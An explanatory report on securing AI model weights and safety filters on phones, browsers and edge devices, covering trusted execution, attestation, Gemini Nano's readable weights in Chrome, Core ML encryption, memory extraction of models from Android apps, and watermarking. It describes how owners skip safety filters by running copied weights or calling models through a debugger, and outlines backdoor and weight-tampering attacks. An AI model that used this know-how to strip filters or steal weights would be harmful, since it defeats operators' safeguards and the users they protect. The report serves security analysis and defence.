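# Protecting AI model weights and runtime safety filters on edge devices

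## Why models run on hardware their operator does not control, and what can go wrong

A trained AI model is stored mostly as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which it learns during training. Anyone who has the weights and a description of the model's structure (its architecture) can run, copy or alter the model. Inference means running the trained model on new input, such as a user's question.

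With most well-known chatbots, the user sends and receives text while the weights stay in data centres, on machines controlled by the operator (the company that owns the model and answers for how it runs). But models increasingly run on edge nodes, which are machines near the user that run inference, such as phones, laptops, local servers in hospitals or factories, and machines at mobile network base stations. An edge node between the user's device and the cloud, such as a gateway or a local server, is also called a fog node. Someone other than the operator may hold the hardware of any edge node. Here, "device owner" means whoever that is, including an ordinary customer, a hospital's IT department or a thief.

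This arrangement raises two questions. The first is whether the operator can keep the weights from the person who owns the machine. The second is whether a runtime safety filter, a check that stops dangerous requests or answers while the model is in use, can still work if that person wants to remove it. The two questions are linked because a filter is normally a separate piece of software and the weights work without it, so anyone who can copy or change the weights can usually run the model unfiltered.

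### Why operators put models on other people's machines

Running a model on the device avoids the delay of sending requests to the cloud over a wide-area network. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this delay as variable and worse on crowded links, such as a mobile network during a stadium event. Laws and internal policies also make it risky to send clinical notes and bank transactions off the device. Long prompts and video clips use up bandwidth when sent to the cloud, and a rural area or disaster zone may have no usable connection.

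Developers also run models on users' devices to save money. Google's *Gemini Nano* documentation, for developers using the company's small model on Android phones, lists lower inference costs alongside privacy and offline use. AI Engineer (2026), reporting on a conference talk about Android, gives the example of a feature that handles banking information. The prompt never goes to a server, the feature works without a network, and there is no server bill for inference. The model uses the phone's battery and storage instead.

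Memory limits the size of the model an operator can ship. A weight stored as a 16-bit number takes two bytes, so a model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 GB for the weights alone. Chen and colleagues point out that this is more than an 80 GB data-centre GPU can hold. Models for phones are far smaller. One with 3 billion weights takes 6 GB at the same precision, or 1.5 GB if the developer rounds each weight to four bits. Small models are also less capable, so some products send hard requests to a larger model on an edge server or in the cloud. An edge server has more memory than a phone, but it may still be in a building the operator does not control.

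### One request, from prompt to answer

When a phone app uses an on-device model to summarise a letter from the bank, the model's weights are already stored on the phone as a file. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", describes the usual formats for mobile models, such as .tflite and .mlmodel. These files hold the model's structure together with its weights, so a program that can open one has nearly everything it needs to run the model.

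To use the model, software called the runtime loads the weights into working memory. It then divides the arithmetic between the phone's CPU and, often, an accelerator, which is a chip such as a GPU or neural processing unit (NPU) that does many multiplications at once. The weights can therefore be readable in storage, in memory and at the accelerator. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper about serving models on GPUs, reports that common frameworks keep the weights in large unbroken blocks of GPU memory for as long as the model is in service, and process them in a predictable order. This layout is good for speed, but it also saves a thief the work of piecing the model together.

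The runtime splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines its input with its own weights and passes on the result. These intermediate results are called activations. In the first phase, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and picks the first token of the answer. In the second, decoding, it produces the rest one token at a time, feeding each new token back in. The model keeps some intermediate values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the entire text at every step. Decoding stops at an end marker or a length limit.

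A safety filter can run at three points on this route. An input filter reads the prompt before the model processes it, and an output filter reads the answer before the user sees it. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations between those two points. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum, *w·h + b*, where *h* is the list of activations from one layer, and *w* and *b* are learned from examples of harmful and harmless requests. It raises a flag when the sum passes a threshold. Google's diagram of AICore, the Android service that runs Gemini Nano, shows safety checks on the input and output, with the weights between them.

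An input filter can stop a request before the phone runs the model on it, but it has to classify the request without seeing the answer. An output filter can read the answer, but the model generates it one token at a time, so the filter must either hold text back or classify unfinished sentences. A probe needs access to the model layer it reads. If the operator hides that layer from the rest of the phone, the probe has to run inside the same protected environment.

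### Three attackers

The weakest attacker is a remote user, who can only send inputs and read answers. Every customer of a cloud chatbot is in this position, and so is anyone who uses a model on somebody else's edge server. A remote user cannot access the weights, but can word a request so that the filter misses it or collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model.

An attacker who owns the device and has full control of its software can read any file, replace the operating system, and attach a debugger to a running app. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) lists code, weights, memory and activations as things this attacker may see and a cloud interface would never expose. Malware can gain the same control without the owner's consent. Operating system kernels are large and have bugs, and *FlexServe* (2026), a design for running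 language models securely on phones, assumes an attacker who has taken over the kernel.

The strongest attacker is a device owner with laboratory equipment, who has all of that software control and can also open the case. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, classifies some physical attacks as basic, such as pulling data out of chilled memory chips, intercepting data on the connections between components, and plugging a malicious device into a port. It classifies attacks as sophisticated if they need long or invasive access, such as scraping a chip open or probing it with an electron microscope.

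Some attackers extract secrets just by measuring a device as it runs, using leaks called side channels. The Consortium gives the example of a chip that multiplies a point on a curve by a secret number, working through the number bit by bit. The chip performs a doubling for every bit, plus an addition when the bit is 1. If the two operations draw different amounts of power, an attacker can work out the secret number from a recording of the chip's power use. Attackers can exploit some side channels from software alone, by timing operations.

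Huang and colleagues describe three kinds of attacker. An input-level adversary controls what goes into the model, a model-level adversary has the model file, and an execution-level adversary watches or disturbs the model as it runs. They rate access to the file as often the more practical assumption, since the app ships to every customer. Watching execution is also practical for attackers who run the app on their own modified phones. They consider control over inputs a strong assumption, because phone users normally control their own inputs. That reasoning holds when a stranger is trying to fool someone else's camera app, but not for safety filters, where the attacker is very often the user typing the prompt.

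### Copied weights and changed weights

The operator risks losing confidentiality if someone copies the weights, and integrity if someone changes the weights or the filter.

Copying a model's weights costs its operator money. RAND, the American research organisation, argued in a 2024 report that weights embody large investments in data, algorithms and computing, and that a thief would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". RAND was writing about the most advanced models, not phone models with 3 billion weights, some of which anyone can download for free. The danger from misuse therefore depends a good deal on how capable the shipped models are. Even so, a small language model is useful for many jobs besides the one it shipped for. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a systematic review by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), describes CoreGuard, a defence designed with the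 risk in mind that a thief could build other products on a stolen model.

Copied weights also make further attacks easier. An adversarial example is an input with small deliberate changes that cause the model to make a mistake. An attacker finds these changes most efficiently by calculating how the output responds to each part of the input. Mobile model formats don't support this calculation, but Huang and colleagues describe a tool called REOM that converts the files back into a form that does. Retraining requires the same support, so someone who holds the weights could also remove the developer's training to refuse dangerous requests. Another method in their survey, Smart App Attack, takes advantage of developers often starting from a public model. It identifies the public model behind an app, builds a similar model and uses that to craft adversarial examples. The attack worked on 38 of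 53 Android apps.

Among integrity attacks, the survey separates backdoors from direct tampering with weights. DeepPayload, a backdoor attack, takes the model file apart, adds a branch that reacts to a chosen trigger, and reassembles the file. TYPHON rewrites selected weights. (The survey's remaining class, energy-latency attacks, drains the battery and slows the model's answers.) One of the simpler attacks leaves the model unchanged but alters the app code that resizes and rotates images before the model receives them, then repackages the app. This attack bears most directly on safety filters because an input filter inside an app also runs before the model, and an owner who can rewrite the image code can delete the filter.

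Huang and colleagues note that custom encryption and unusual frameworks make it hard to recover a complete, working model, and that an attacker who wants to change a model's behaviour by editing its weights has to find which of its many weights control that behaviour.

Defensive research has concentrated on theft. The selection table in the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues gives a total of 61 papers from 2019 to 2025, though the introduction gives 71. Of the 61, 17 present attacks and 44 present defences. By the review's count, 27 works on defence address theft of intellectual property, three address integrity, and none addresses adversarial inputs, which six of the attack papers cover. Only five of the defences are designed specifically for language models. The review's search was for work on protecting models, so it probably missed studies of safety filters. Even so, three papers on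 integrity give developers little to draw on when protecting a filter on a phone that an attacker controls.

### Encryption at rest, protected execution and attestation

Encryption at rest scrambles stored data, so it protects a model from someone who has only the file. Similarly, a thief who removes an encrypted disk from a laptop can't read it, but the owner can after typing the password. Ordinary processors cannot do useful arithmetic on scrambled weights, so the runtime decrypts them first, and Huang and colleagues describe tools that then copy the model out of memory. Homomorphic encryption does allow calculation on encrypted data, but Tsiatsikas and colleagues warn that it may be impractical on small devices.

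A trusted execution environment, or TEE, protects data while a program is using it. The hardware isolates the TEE so that even the operating system cannot read the data or alter the code inside. Arm's version, TrustZone, is widespread in phones. *TrustZone Explained*, by Ngabonziza, Martin and colleagues, describes it as a split of the machine's resources into a secure world and a normal world. The normal world includes Android, the browser, the messaging app and, in most designs, the accelerators. Arm's *SoC and CPU System-Wide Approach to Security* lists authentication, payment and the storage of cryptographic keys as typical uses of the TEE. In a fingerprint check, for example, the secure world stores the print and does the comparison, and the banking app in the normal world receives only a yes or a no.

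Ordinary TEEs can hold something as small as a fingerprint, but they have too little memory and computing power to run a whole language model by themselves. A phone whose memory is full of other apps is also slow to free several gigabytes in one block. TZ-LLM and FlexServe let the protected area grow when the model needs it, TEESlice puts only the sensitive parts of a model inside, and ArrowCloak disguises the weights before sending them to an accelerator in the normal world.

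Remote attestation lets a distant operator check what a machine is running before trusting it. *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives an example almost identical to the problem in this report. A manufacturer sells a device containing a machine learning model and wants to hide the model from attackers, possibly including the customer. The model can ship encrypted. Before the device can run it, the device's protected environment reports on its own state, and the manufacturer's service releases the decryption key only if the report passes.

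The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) describes the contents of such a report. The hardware computes a hash of the running code, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes, and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. The chip maker has vouched for that key. The recipient checks the signatures and compares the hash with the expected value. If the owner has altered the code, the hash does not match and the device does not receive the decryption key. The hash can cover a safety filter as well as the software that runs the model, so attestation can help with both of the operator's problems.

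This scheme is a poor fit for phones. ANSSI leaves TrustZone out of its analysis because TrustZone does not itself provide measurement and remote attestation of the code it runs. ANSSI adds that in recent years manufacturers have reserved their newer attestable TEEs for server chips.

Physical access is the harder problem. The Consortium expects TEEs to address the basic physical attacks, but the vendors promise less. According to ANSSI, their security targets explicitly exclude physical attacks, and *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) names two that AMD and Intel exclude: microscope probing and fault injection (disturbing a chip until it makes an error the attacker can use). This is reasonable for a cloud, where the provider can control access to the hardware. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft written mainly for cloud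 services, leaves probing and glitching to the provider's physical security, but notes that attackers of embedded devices often have the hardware in hand. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes an extreme version of the cloud approach, with purpose-built sites, one-way data links and restricted physical access to keep out the most capable states. An operator who ships weights to phones cannot restrict physical access to them, and the attacker may be the customer.

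## Gemini Nano in Chrome: weights stored as a readable file

Google's Chrome browser installs a version of the language model Gemini Nano on ordinary desktop computers and stores its weights in a file called weights.bin inside the user's Chrome folder. Google doesn't try to hide the weights from the computers' owners. Some phone apps encrypt their model files, but people who copied this one in 2024 could load it in other software without modifying it. Google builds Chrome on the open-source project Chromium, whose *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* state that it is "not possible to prevent people using Chrome from seeing model weights" on the devices where Chrome runs.

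### How the file reaches a computer

Chrome normally downloads the model the first time a website or browser feature calls a function that needs it, such as one that summarises text. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) describes the steps. Chrome first runs a small graphics program to estimate the speed of the computer's GPU. Depending on the result, it downloads a variant with about 4 billion weights or one with about 2 billion. Some computers can run the model on the CPU instead. Chrome doesn't download the model to computers that don't meet the requirements for either processor.

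All the features that need a language model share this one copy. Chen and Iyengar (2025), in *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM*, explain that a computer can't practically hold a separate multi-billion-weight model for each feature. Google specialises the shared model with small add-ons called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters. An adapter leaves a layer's large grid of weights, *W*, unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller grids, *B* and *A*, so the layer uses *W + BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, the adapter holds only 65,536. Chrome's proofreading function, for example, uses an adapter that Chrome downloads only when something calls that function.

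Chrome checks for a new model when the browser starts and for new adapters every day. Each model update is a complete download because, according to Google, the weights can differ so much between versions that computing and applying the differences would be slow. Chrome keeps using the old model until the new one is ready. It deletes the model automatically if the disk is nearly full or a company's IT policy turns the feature off.

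The file has grown. Willison (2024), in *Chrome Prompt Playground*, found about 1.7 GB in the folder of Chrome Canary, an early test version of the browser. dejanseo's *gemini_nano_v2 / weights.bin*, a copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is 3.17 GB. Kerns (2026) reports in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* that the installed size was about 4 GB by August 2026, and that Chrome required about 20 GB of free disk space before starting the download. Some of the difference between reported sizes may come from the two variants rather than from growth.

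Many people learned of the file only in May 2026, when the computer scientist Alexander Hanff published *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* on the website That Privacy Guy. Hanff had created a new Chrome profile on a Mac for an automated survey of websites, in which a program opened each page and waited, with no keyboard or mouse input. The Mac's log of file changes for the next day shows Chrome creating the model's folder and moving the finished weights into it 14 minutes and 28 seconds later. Hanff argues that this broke Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the person requested. He attributes the download to a background-download setting in Chrome, but a website in the survey could also have triggered it by calling the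 model, which Google says starts the download. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reports finding the file in the same place on another Mac and agrees that Chrome never asks for consent.

In a reply published in Android Authority's *Is Chrome's 4GB 'weights.bin' file spyware?* (2026), Google said that it had offered the model in Chrome since 2024, that the model powers scam detection and features for web developers without sending the user's data to the cloud, and that it uninstalls itself when the computer runs low on resources. In February, Google had begun rolling out a setting to turn the model off and remove it. If a user deleted the file by hand, Chrome downloaded it again after a restart. Google rewrote its help page around the end of July and, according to Digital Trends' *Google quietly rewrote Chrome's AI documentation*, now describes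 the setting as the only supported way to control the downloads. The dispute concerned consent and disk space, and Google's reply did not mention the secrecy of the weights.

### What users copied

By then people had been sharing the weights for almost two years. Around June 2024, a Hugging Face user called wave-on-discord posted *gemini nano extracted from chrome*. The upload's file list includes a 1.78 GB weights.bin file, a manifest and a 253-byte configuration file. The user reported that the weights load in MediaPipe, Google's public software library for running models on a device. A second uploader took the file from a later test version of Chrome and posted it as *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, with a short web page that runs it in MediaPipe.

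*Gemini Nano Safetensors*, a copy that someone converted to another file format, identifies the model as Gemini Nano 2, with 3.24 billion weights. If the 1.78 GB file holds the same model, it uses about 4.4 bits per weight, as expected from rounding each weight to four bits and storing a little extra information about scale. The converted copy stores each weight as a 32-bit number, which makes the file several times larger but can't restore the precision lost when Google rounded the weights.

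It's less clear how much training the copied model had received. A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers usually then train it on examples of requests and good answers, which is called instruction tuning, and often teach it to refuse dangerous requests at around the same stage. Wave-on-discord first described the copy as a base model that wouldn't be very coherent, then added that it seemed to have had some instruction tuning. The user also mentioned an adapter but didn't know its purpose. These are one person's impressions from trying the model, so they don't establish how much refusal training it had.

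The weights were harder to use with other software. In BoscoTheDog's Hugging Face thread *Oh man*, users tried to convert them for llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on home computers. They treated the model as if it had the structure of Gemma, a related family of Google models, and the resulting files were broken or wouldn't run. One user concluded that llama.cpp would have to add support for Gemini Nano's own structure. The undocumented architecture hindered some reuse, but it was a weak defence because Google's own library already ran the file.

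Google has no practical way to recall the copies. Another Hugging Face page repeats the second uploader's post, and in *Upload 6 files*, apparently from January 2026, a user called SanFengLee added more files to a Gemini Nano repository. When Google fixes a fault in the model, Chrome replaces the file on users' computers, but anyone with an older copy can keep using it.

### The checks Chrome runs around the model

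Chrome's main text filter is a separate, smaller model. It scores text in several categories, such as toxicity, sexual content and health, according to Chromium's *text safety model metadata.proto* (2023), a file that defines the filter's settings. Each browser feature has its own thresholds, and Chrome filters the text when its score in any category reaches or exceeds the feature's threshold for that category. Text with a toxicity score of 0.7 would be filtered in a feature with a toxicity threshold of 0.6, but the same score would pass if the threshold were 0.8. The settings can also limit the check to certain languages.

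A later version of the same file lets each check read either the request or the response, so the filter can cover both. The Chromium code change *Allow text safety requirement to be configurable per feature* moved the choice of whether to require the check from one global setting to each feature's settings. It also lets Chrome load the text-safety and language-detection models alongside the main one even when the current feature doesn't require them.

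Chrome checks the partial text of an answer as the model produces it. Since a change called *Do a separate safety eval for complete response*, it also always checks the finished answer, which the developers added because the complete answer may have different thresholds. If a feature displays text as it arrives, the user may read part of an answer before it fails the final check.

These checks run on the user's computer. Hanff's log shows four additional models arriving in the browser profile at the same moment as the weights, and Hanff identifies them as text-safety and prompt-routing models. They are stored in a different folder from weights.bin, and neither of the 2024 uploads includes them. The code in the second uploader's MediaPipe page passes whatever the user types to Gemini Nano and displays the answer. It never calls a text-safety model, because Chrome handled that step and is no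 longer running Gemini Nano.

A filter in the surrounding program therefore restricts only the people who use that program. Training changes the weights themselves, so if Google trained Gemini Nano to refuse certain requests, a copy will refuse them too, unless somebody finds a wording that gets past the training or retrains the model.

An owner can also avoid the filter by altering the browser, without copying anything. According to Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ*, Chrome can't defend itself against someone who controls the user's account. Its AI guardrails "do not form a security boundary", and a prompt that gets inappropriate output past them doesn't count as a security bug. The developers ask people to report such cases through the feedback button.

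The filters are still useful for catching accidental output, even if a device's owner can bypass them with a debugger. Most people who ask a browser to summarise a page aren't attacking it, and they would rather not see abusive text in the summary. The guidelines recommend filtering output where possible for this sort of reason, since models can produce inappropriate material even when nobody is trying to make them.

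### When the exposure is acceptable

Google loses little by leaving these weights readable. Chen and Iyengar direct developers to free models, including Gemma and Qwen, that run on the same software as Gemini Nano. Someone who wants a small language model without a filter can download one of those instead of copying Gemini Nano. Competitors might learn something from the weights, but a model that fits on a laptop is a small part of what Google has built.

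Leaving the weights readable lets Google run Gemini Nano on more computers. Hiding them would require protected hardware that many Windows, Mac and Linux computers lack or don't make available to browsers, so Google would have to exclude many of the machines it now reaches. Chen and Iyengar describe Chrome as the widest deployment of Gemini Nano, and say their software reaches hundreds of millions of devices across Google's products.

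That trade-off makes sense only if the model is no more dangerous than the free alternatives. If a future browser model were much better than any of them at helping with a cyberattack, for example, people who had it installed could remove the filter and use that ability, and a later update couldn't take it back. The operator would need to test the model for such abilities without its filters, because some people will run it that way. Readable weights are also a bad idea if the training data was private. Chromium's guidelines warn that a model trained on data from a person's device may contain information about that person, and tell developers to treat its weights as sensitive.

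An installed model can also be abused without being copied. In *Living off the Local Model*, Fleshman and Lucas (2026) found that an intruder who already has access to a computer can use its browser's model maliciously. Google treats this situation as outside Chrome's threat model.

Scam detection is a harder case for open weights, because the attacker is a stranger and Chrome is trying to protect the device owner. When a web page behaves like a technical-support scam, for example by trying to lock the keyboard, Chrome gives the page's contents to Gemini Nano and asks about details such as the page's purpose. A scammer with a copy of the model could privately test different wordings until it described the page as harmless. Dejan's *What does Gemini think about your brand?* reports that Chrome's instructions to the model were also readable, in a configuration file on disk in a developer version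 of the browser. The scammer writes the whole page, and Chromium's guidelines tell developers to assume that anyone who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output.

Google says that Chrome completes this check off the device by sending the model's findings to Safe Browsing, the company's online service for identifying dangerous sites, which makes the final decision. A scammer can test a page against a copy of Gemini Nano on their own computer, but must expose the page to Safe Browsing to find out whether it passes.

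## Model files in phone apps and Apple's systems: what encryption protects

Google leaves Gemini Nano's weights readable in Chrome, but Apple lets app developers encrypt a model before they ship it with Core ML, its framework for running models on iPhones, iPads and Macs. Someone who unpacks the app finds only encrypted weights. The device has to decrypt them to run the model, though, and researchers have copied models out of Android apps at that point.

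### From the developer's key to the phone's memory

Apple's *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (2020), a talk for developers, describes the procedure. The developer clicks a button in Xcode, Apple's program for building apps, and Xcode requests a key from Apple's cloud. The cloud generates a key for the developer's team, keeps a copy and sends another back as a file. The developer then adds "--encrypt", followed by the location of the key file, to the app's build settings (Apple, *Encrypting a Model in Your App*). Each time Xcode builds the app after that, it compiles the model into the form that phones run and encrypts the result.

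The encrypted model reaches the phone inside the app or as a separate download. The first time the app loads it, the operating system fetches the key from Apple's cloud and stores it on the device. Core ML decrypts the model into working memory and leaves the file on disk encrypted. Later loads use the stored key, so according to Apple, the phone needs a network connection only once.

The security consultant Dawid Pastuszak tried to break this system from outside. In *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, Pastuszak (2026) explains that the key file shows Apple uses AES-128, a standard cipher with 2^128 possible keys. There are far too many to try one by one, so a thief needs the real key. FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, handles both the key download and the decryption, and Apple has deliberately made FairPlay's code hard to follow. Pastuszak found that the phone's request for a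 key contains a key number, the model's name and the developer's team number, but could not work out how to forge a request or get the key off a phone.

Pastuszak then used the model without decrypting the file, by attaching a debugger to the running app, tracing the Core ML function that makes predictions, and calling it with new inputs. An attacker who does this can use the model but doesn't get a copy of its weights, although they could collect enough answers to train an imitation. Calling the model directly also skips any safety filter in the app, just as running a copy of Gemini Nano outside Chrome does.

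Apple says the decrypted model exists only in memory, but someone with full control of the phone's software can read the weights there. Pastuszak's article doesn't describe copying Core ML weights this way. The better evidence on how often copying weights from memory works comes from Android.

### When the key doesn't arrive

Encryption makes the app depend on a server that the developer doesn't run. In July 2025, a developer reported on Apple's forum, in the thread *ML models failed to decrypt and load*, that the models in a released app had suddenly stopped decrypting without any change to the code. Apple's server was returning an error that it had no record of the key. The developer could have made a new key, but existing users wouldn't have received it until they updated the app. Another forum member, yongzhi.guo, replied that all of their team's users had hit the same error and that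 the models had loaded normally again the next day.

Yongzhi.guo's team suspected an outage at Apple, but nobody from Apple confirmed one in the thread. It is odd that all the users lost access, because if phones fetch the key only once, those that already had it should have kept working. Either phones contact the server more often than Apple's talk suggests, or the team was counting only people loading a model for the first time.

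In its talk, Apple advises developers to catch this error and tell the user to connect to a network or try again later. A developer could also include an unencrypted backup model in the app, but then anyone could copy that model.

Decryption can also fail on the phone. In June 2026, the developer of an image-effects app wrote in *Encrypted CoreML model load failed with error* that some devices stop decrypting models until the user restarts the phone or reinstalls the app. The developer could reproduce the fault by repeatedly launching the app, loading a model and force-closing the app, which took a few hundred rounds. The developer believes the operating system fails to clean up after an app that closes abruptly.

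In June 2026, Apple introduced Core AI, a newer framework for on-device models. When an app first loads a model, Core AI adapts it to the phone's chip and operating system version. It keeps the adapted model in a cache that a group of apps can share (InfoQ, 2026). Apple's introductory talk, *Meet Core AI* (2026), covers this cache and models with up to 70 billion weights, but does not mention encrypting the original or cached model. A developer with valuable weights would want to find out whether both can be encrypted before moving from Core ML.

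### Copying encrypted models out of Android apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. Of these, 1,468 ran machine learning on the phone, and 602 of those (41%) didn't encrypt their models at all. Anyone could copy the unencrypted models by downloading the app and unpacking it. Most of the machine-learning apps came from the Chinese stores, where encryption was more common. On the largest Chinese store in the sample, 66% of machine-learning apps encrypted their models, compared with 26% on Google Play.

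To sort the apps, the researchers wrote a program that searched each one for the names of machine-learning libraries and for files that looked like models. It then measured how random each model file was by calculating its entropy, *H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of the file's bytes that have the value *i*. If all 256 possible byte values are equally common, as in well-encrypted data, *H* is 8. Ordinary model files mostly scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The researchers set the threshold for encryption at 7.99, after ruling out compressed files, which also look random. They counted a model as unprotected if the developer had only disguised it, for example by removing the names of its layers, because a thief can still run such a model.

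The researchers then attacked the encrypted models with methods they describe as unsophisticated. They installed an app on their own phone and used Frida, a public tool for inserting code into running programs, to detect when the app released a large block of memory. Apps rarely erased the decrypted model first, so the block usually still contained all of it. This method alone captured 12 of the 15 extracted models listed in the paper. If it failed, the researchers could save the app's entire working memory or intercept the functions that loaded and decrypted the model. Erasing the model after use would defeat the first method, but the weights would still be in memory while the model was running.

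The researchers tried 82 apps and got the machine-learning feature to run in 29. Many of the others were loan or banking apps that required a local phone number or bank account. The researchers extracted models from 18 of the 29 apps, which is 62%, although the paper says 66%. This rate can't be generalized to all encrypted apps, because the researchers picked the Chinese apps for popularity and variety and could only attack the ones they managed to operate.

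Extra layers of encryption didn't help much. One loan app encrypted each of its models, then encrypted the archive that held them. Sun and colleagues still found the decrypted models in memory, because the app had to undo both layers before it could use them. Many apps also buy the same models from a few suppliers, so the 18 successful extractions exposed models used by 347 apps. A thief who wants a widely sold model can pick whichever of its apps is easiest to attack.

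Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later had less success with this approach in *THEMIS*. When they tried it on several Android apps, it failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. In some cases the tool copied the weights but missed part of the accompanying description needed to use the model, such as the input format. In others, the app decrypted its model with a function that the tool didn't recognise, so the tool saved a block of memory that the app had never filled.

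These failures reflect the tool's limits more than the strength of encryption. A missing description doesn't hide the weights, and Huang and colleagues recovered many of the descriptions by recording the data that the app exchanged with its model during a run. On 21 encrypted models from Google Play, the older method extracted 7 (33%) and theirs extracted 19 (90%). The improved tool still failed in some apps because of unfamiliar decryption functions, but a patient attacker could study one valuable app by hand.

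The same 403 apps contained 1,345 unencrypted models. Huang and colleagues looked for files with the usual names for one common format, so they probably missed some encrypted models with unusual names. Even so, most developers on Google Play still appeared to be leaving their models readable.

Some developers instead compile a model into machine code, so the app contains no recognisable model file. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reverses this process. It uses a language model to identify which operation each piece of code performs, then runs the program on a simple input and reads the weights as the program uses them. It rebuilt nearly identical models from 88 compiled programs. For another eight, compiled from models with rounded weights, its copies behaved similarly but were less exact, with an average accuracy of 72%.

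### Readable weights in Apple's own systems

Apple leaves many of the models in its own operating systems unencrypted. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 Core ML artifacts (model files, folders and loose weight files) and found readable weights in 368 of them. Most of the artifacts came from system images for iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple TVs that anyone can download. The rest came from an older iPhone and a virtual iPhone that was jailbroken to remove Apple's usual software restrictions. The researchers counted copies on different platforms separately, so there are fewer than 1,137 distinct models. For example, all 22 files of one type on the iPad were identical to files on the iPhone.

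Their program counted an artifact as readable if it found weights in the places where certain model formats normally keep them. For other compiled models, it read a sample of up to 64 KiB from each weight file as a series of 32-bit floating-point numbers. It required at least 95% of the numbers to be finite and their standard deviation to be below one million. The standard deviation limit excludes encrypted data. Real weights are mostly small, but encrypted data looks like random bytes. When read as 32-bit numbers, random bytes are nearly always finite, but many are extremely large, so their standard deviation is far above the limit.

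This test also accepts samples in which every number is the same, such as a run of zeros, even though they reveal nothing about the rest of the file. Of the 281 weight files that passed, 43 did so only on such samples. Excluding them reduces the count to 238 files and the amount of readable data from about 370 MiB to 177 MiB. Agyemang and colleagues don't say how many of the 368 artifacts would remain if constant samples were excluded. They call 368 a lower bound because the program may have missed readable weights outside its samples, but the constant samples could also have made it too high. The other 769 artifacts aren't necessarily encrypted. Some store their weights in rounded form, which makes the file smaller but doesn't encrypt it.

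These are mostly small models for single tasks, such as sorting text messages, predicting when a battery will finish charging or choosing which widget to suggest, so a competitor would gain little by copying them. One model's weights take up 208 bytes, and all the weight files that the researchers inventoried, readable or not, total about 763 MiB, roughly a fifth of the size of Gemini Nano in Chrome.

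A spammer might gain more from one of the readable models, which sorts text messages in Indian English into promotional and transactional ones. Agyemang and colleagues put invisible characters between the letters of 20 test messages that the model had classified correctly, and it then misclassified 13. A spammer with a copy of the model could try out such tricks without sending any messages. For the US English version, Apple also ships a readable settings file that sets the minimum score for labeling a message promotional at 0.85. The test was small and measured only the model's labels, so it doesn't show how many altered messages would reach a real inbox.

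Apple seals the part of the disk that holds most of these models, which protects them from changes but not from reading. The researchers could still alter a model's answers on the jailbroken device by editing 16 bytes of its weights.

### Marking a model to recognise copies

Huang and colleagues extracted models to watermark them. With this kind of watermark, the owner secretly makes a model give a chosen wrong answer when an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model works normally on other images. In one of the test apps, which recognises banknotes, the watermarked model identified a 20-euro note with the trigger as 50 euros. An owner who suspects that another app contains a stolen copy can show it images with the trigger and count how often it gives the chosen answer. This works even if the thief has encrypted the copy, because the owner only needs to use the app.

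The researchers designed THEMIS for app stores, which could watermark models on behalf of developers who don't know how. The tool extracts the model from the app, rebuilds the file in a form that allows changes, alters some weights and puts the model back. It can't train the model in the usual way, because mobile formats don't support the necessary calculations, so it solves an equation for the last layer instead. That layer computes a score for each possible label:

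*T = XW + b*

Here *X* holds the activations entering the layer, with one row for each image, *W* holds the layer's weights, and *b* is a set of constants. For images with the trigger, THEMIS swaps the score of the correct label with the score of the planted one, which gives a new table of scores, *T′*. It then calculates weights that produce those scores:

*W′ = X⁺(T′ − b)*

*X⁺* is the Moore–Penrose inverse of *X*, which gives the closest fit when no exact solution exists.

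The researchers tested 100 watermarked models and 100 clean ones to set the threshold for a match, which was giving the planted answers on 40% of the trigger images. Models watermarked with this method scored above 80%. Watermarking reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point when the app store had plenty of suitable images. With only synthetic images, the reduction was between about 3.5 and 13 points, which is a large loss for an app that recognises skin cancer. THEMIS watermarked 327 of the 403 apps. It failed on apps that resist repackaging and on encrypted models that it couldn't extract.

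The watermark survived in imitation models that the researchers trained on a marked model's answers. They didn't test whether a thief could remove it by retraining the stolen model itself, arguing that mobile models are read-only. This argument is weak because THEMIS makes the files writable, and REOM, an earlier research tool, converts them into a form that supports training. The researchers also suggest limiting THEMIS to authorised app stores so that thieves can't misuse it, but they have published its source code.

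Even a watermark that nobody can remove is evidence an owner can use only after a theft. It can help the owner prove that a rival's app contains a stolen model, and the risk of getting caught may deter some companies. But the owner has no chance to test a copy that someone runs privately.

### How much encryption helps against a device owner

When a model file is encrypted, someone who only downloads the app and unpacks it on a computer can't read the model, and a simple script can't collect readable models from thousands of apps. To copy the model, an attacker has to run the app, sometimes with a real account, and find the decrypted model in memory. Few people would do this for a small model that resembles free alternatives.

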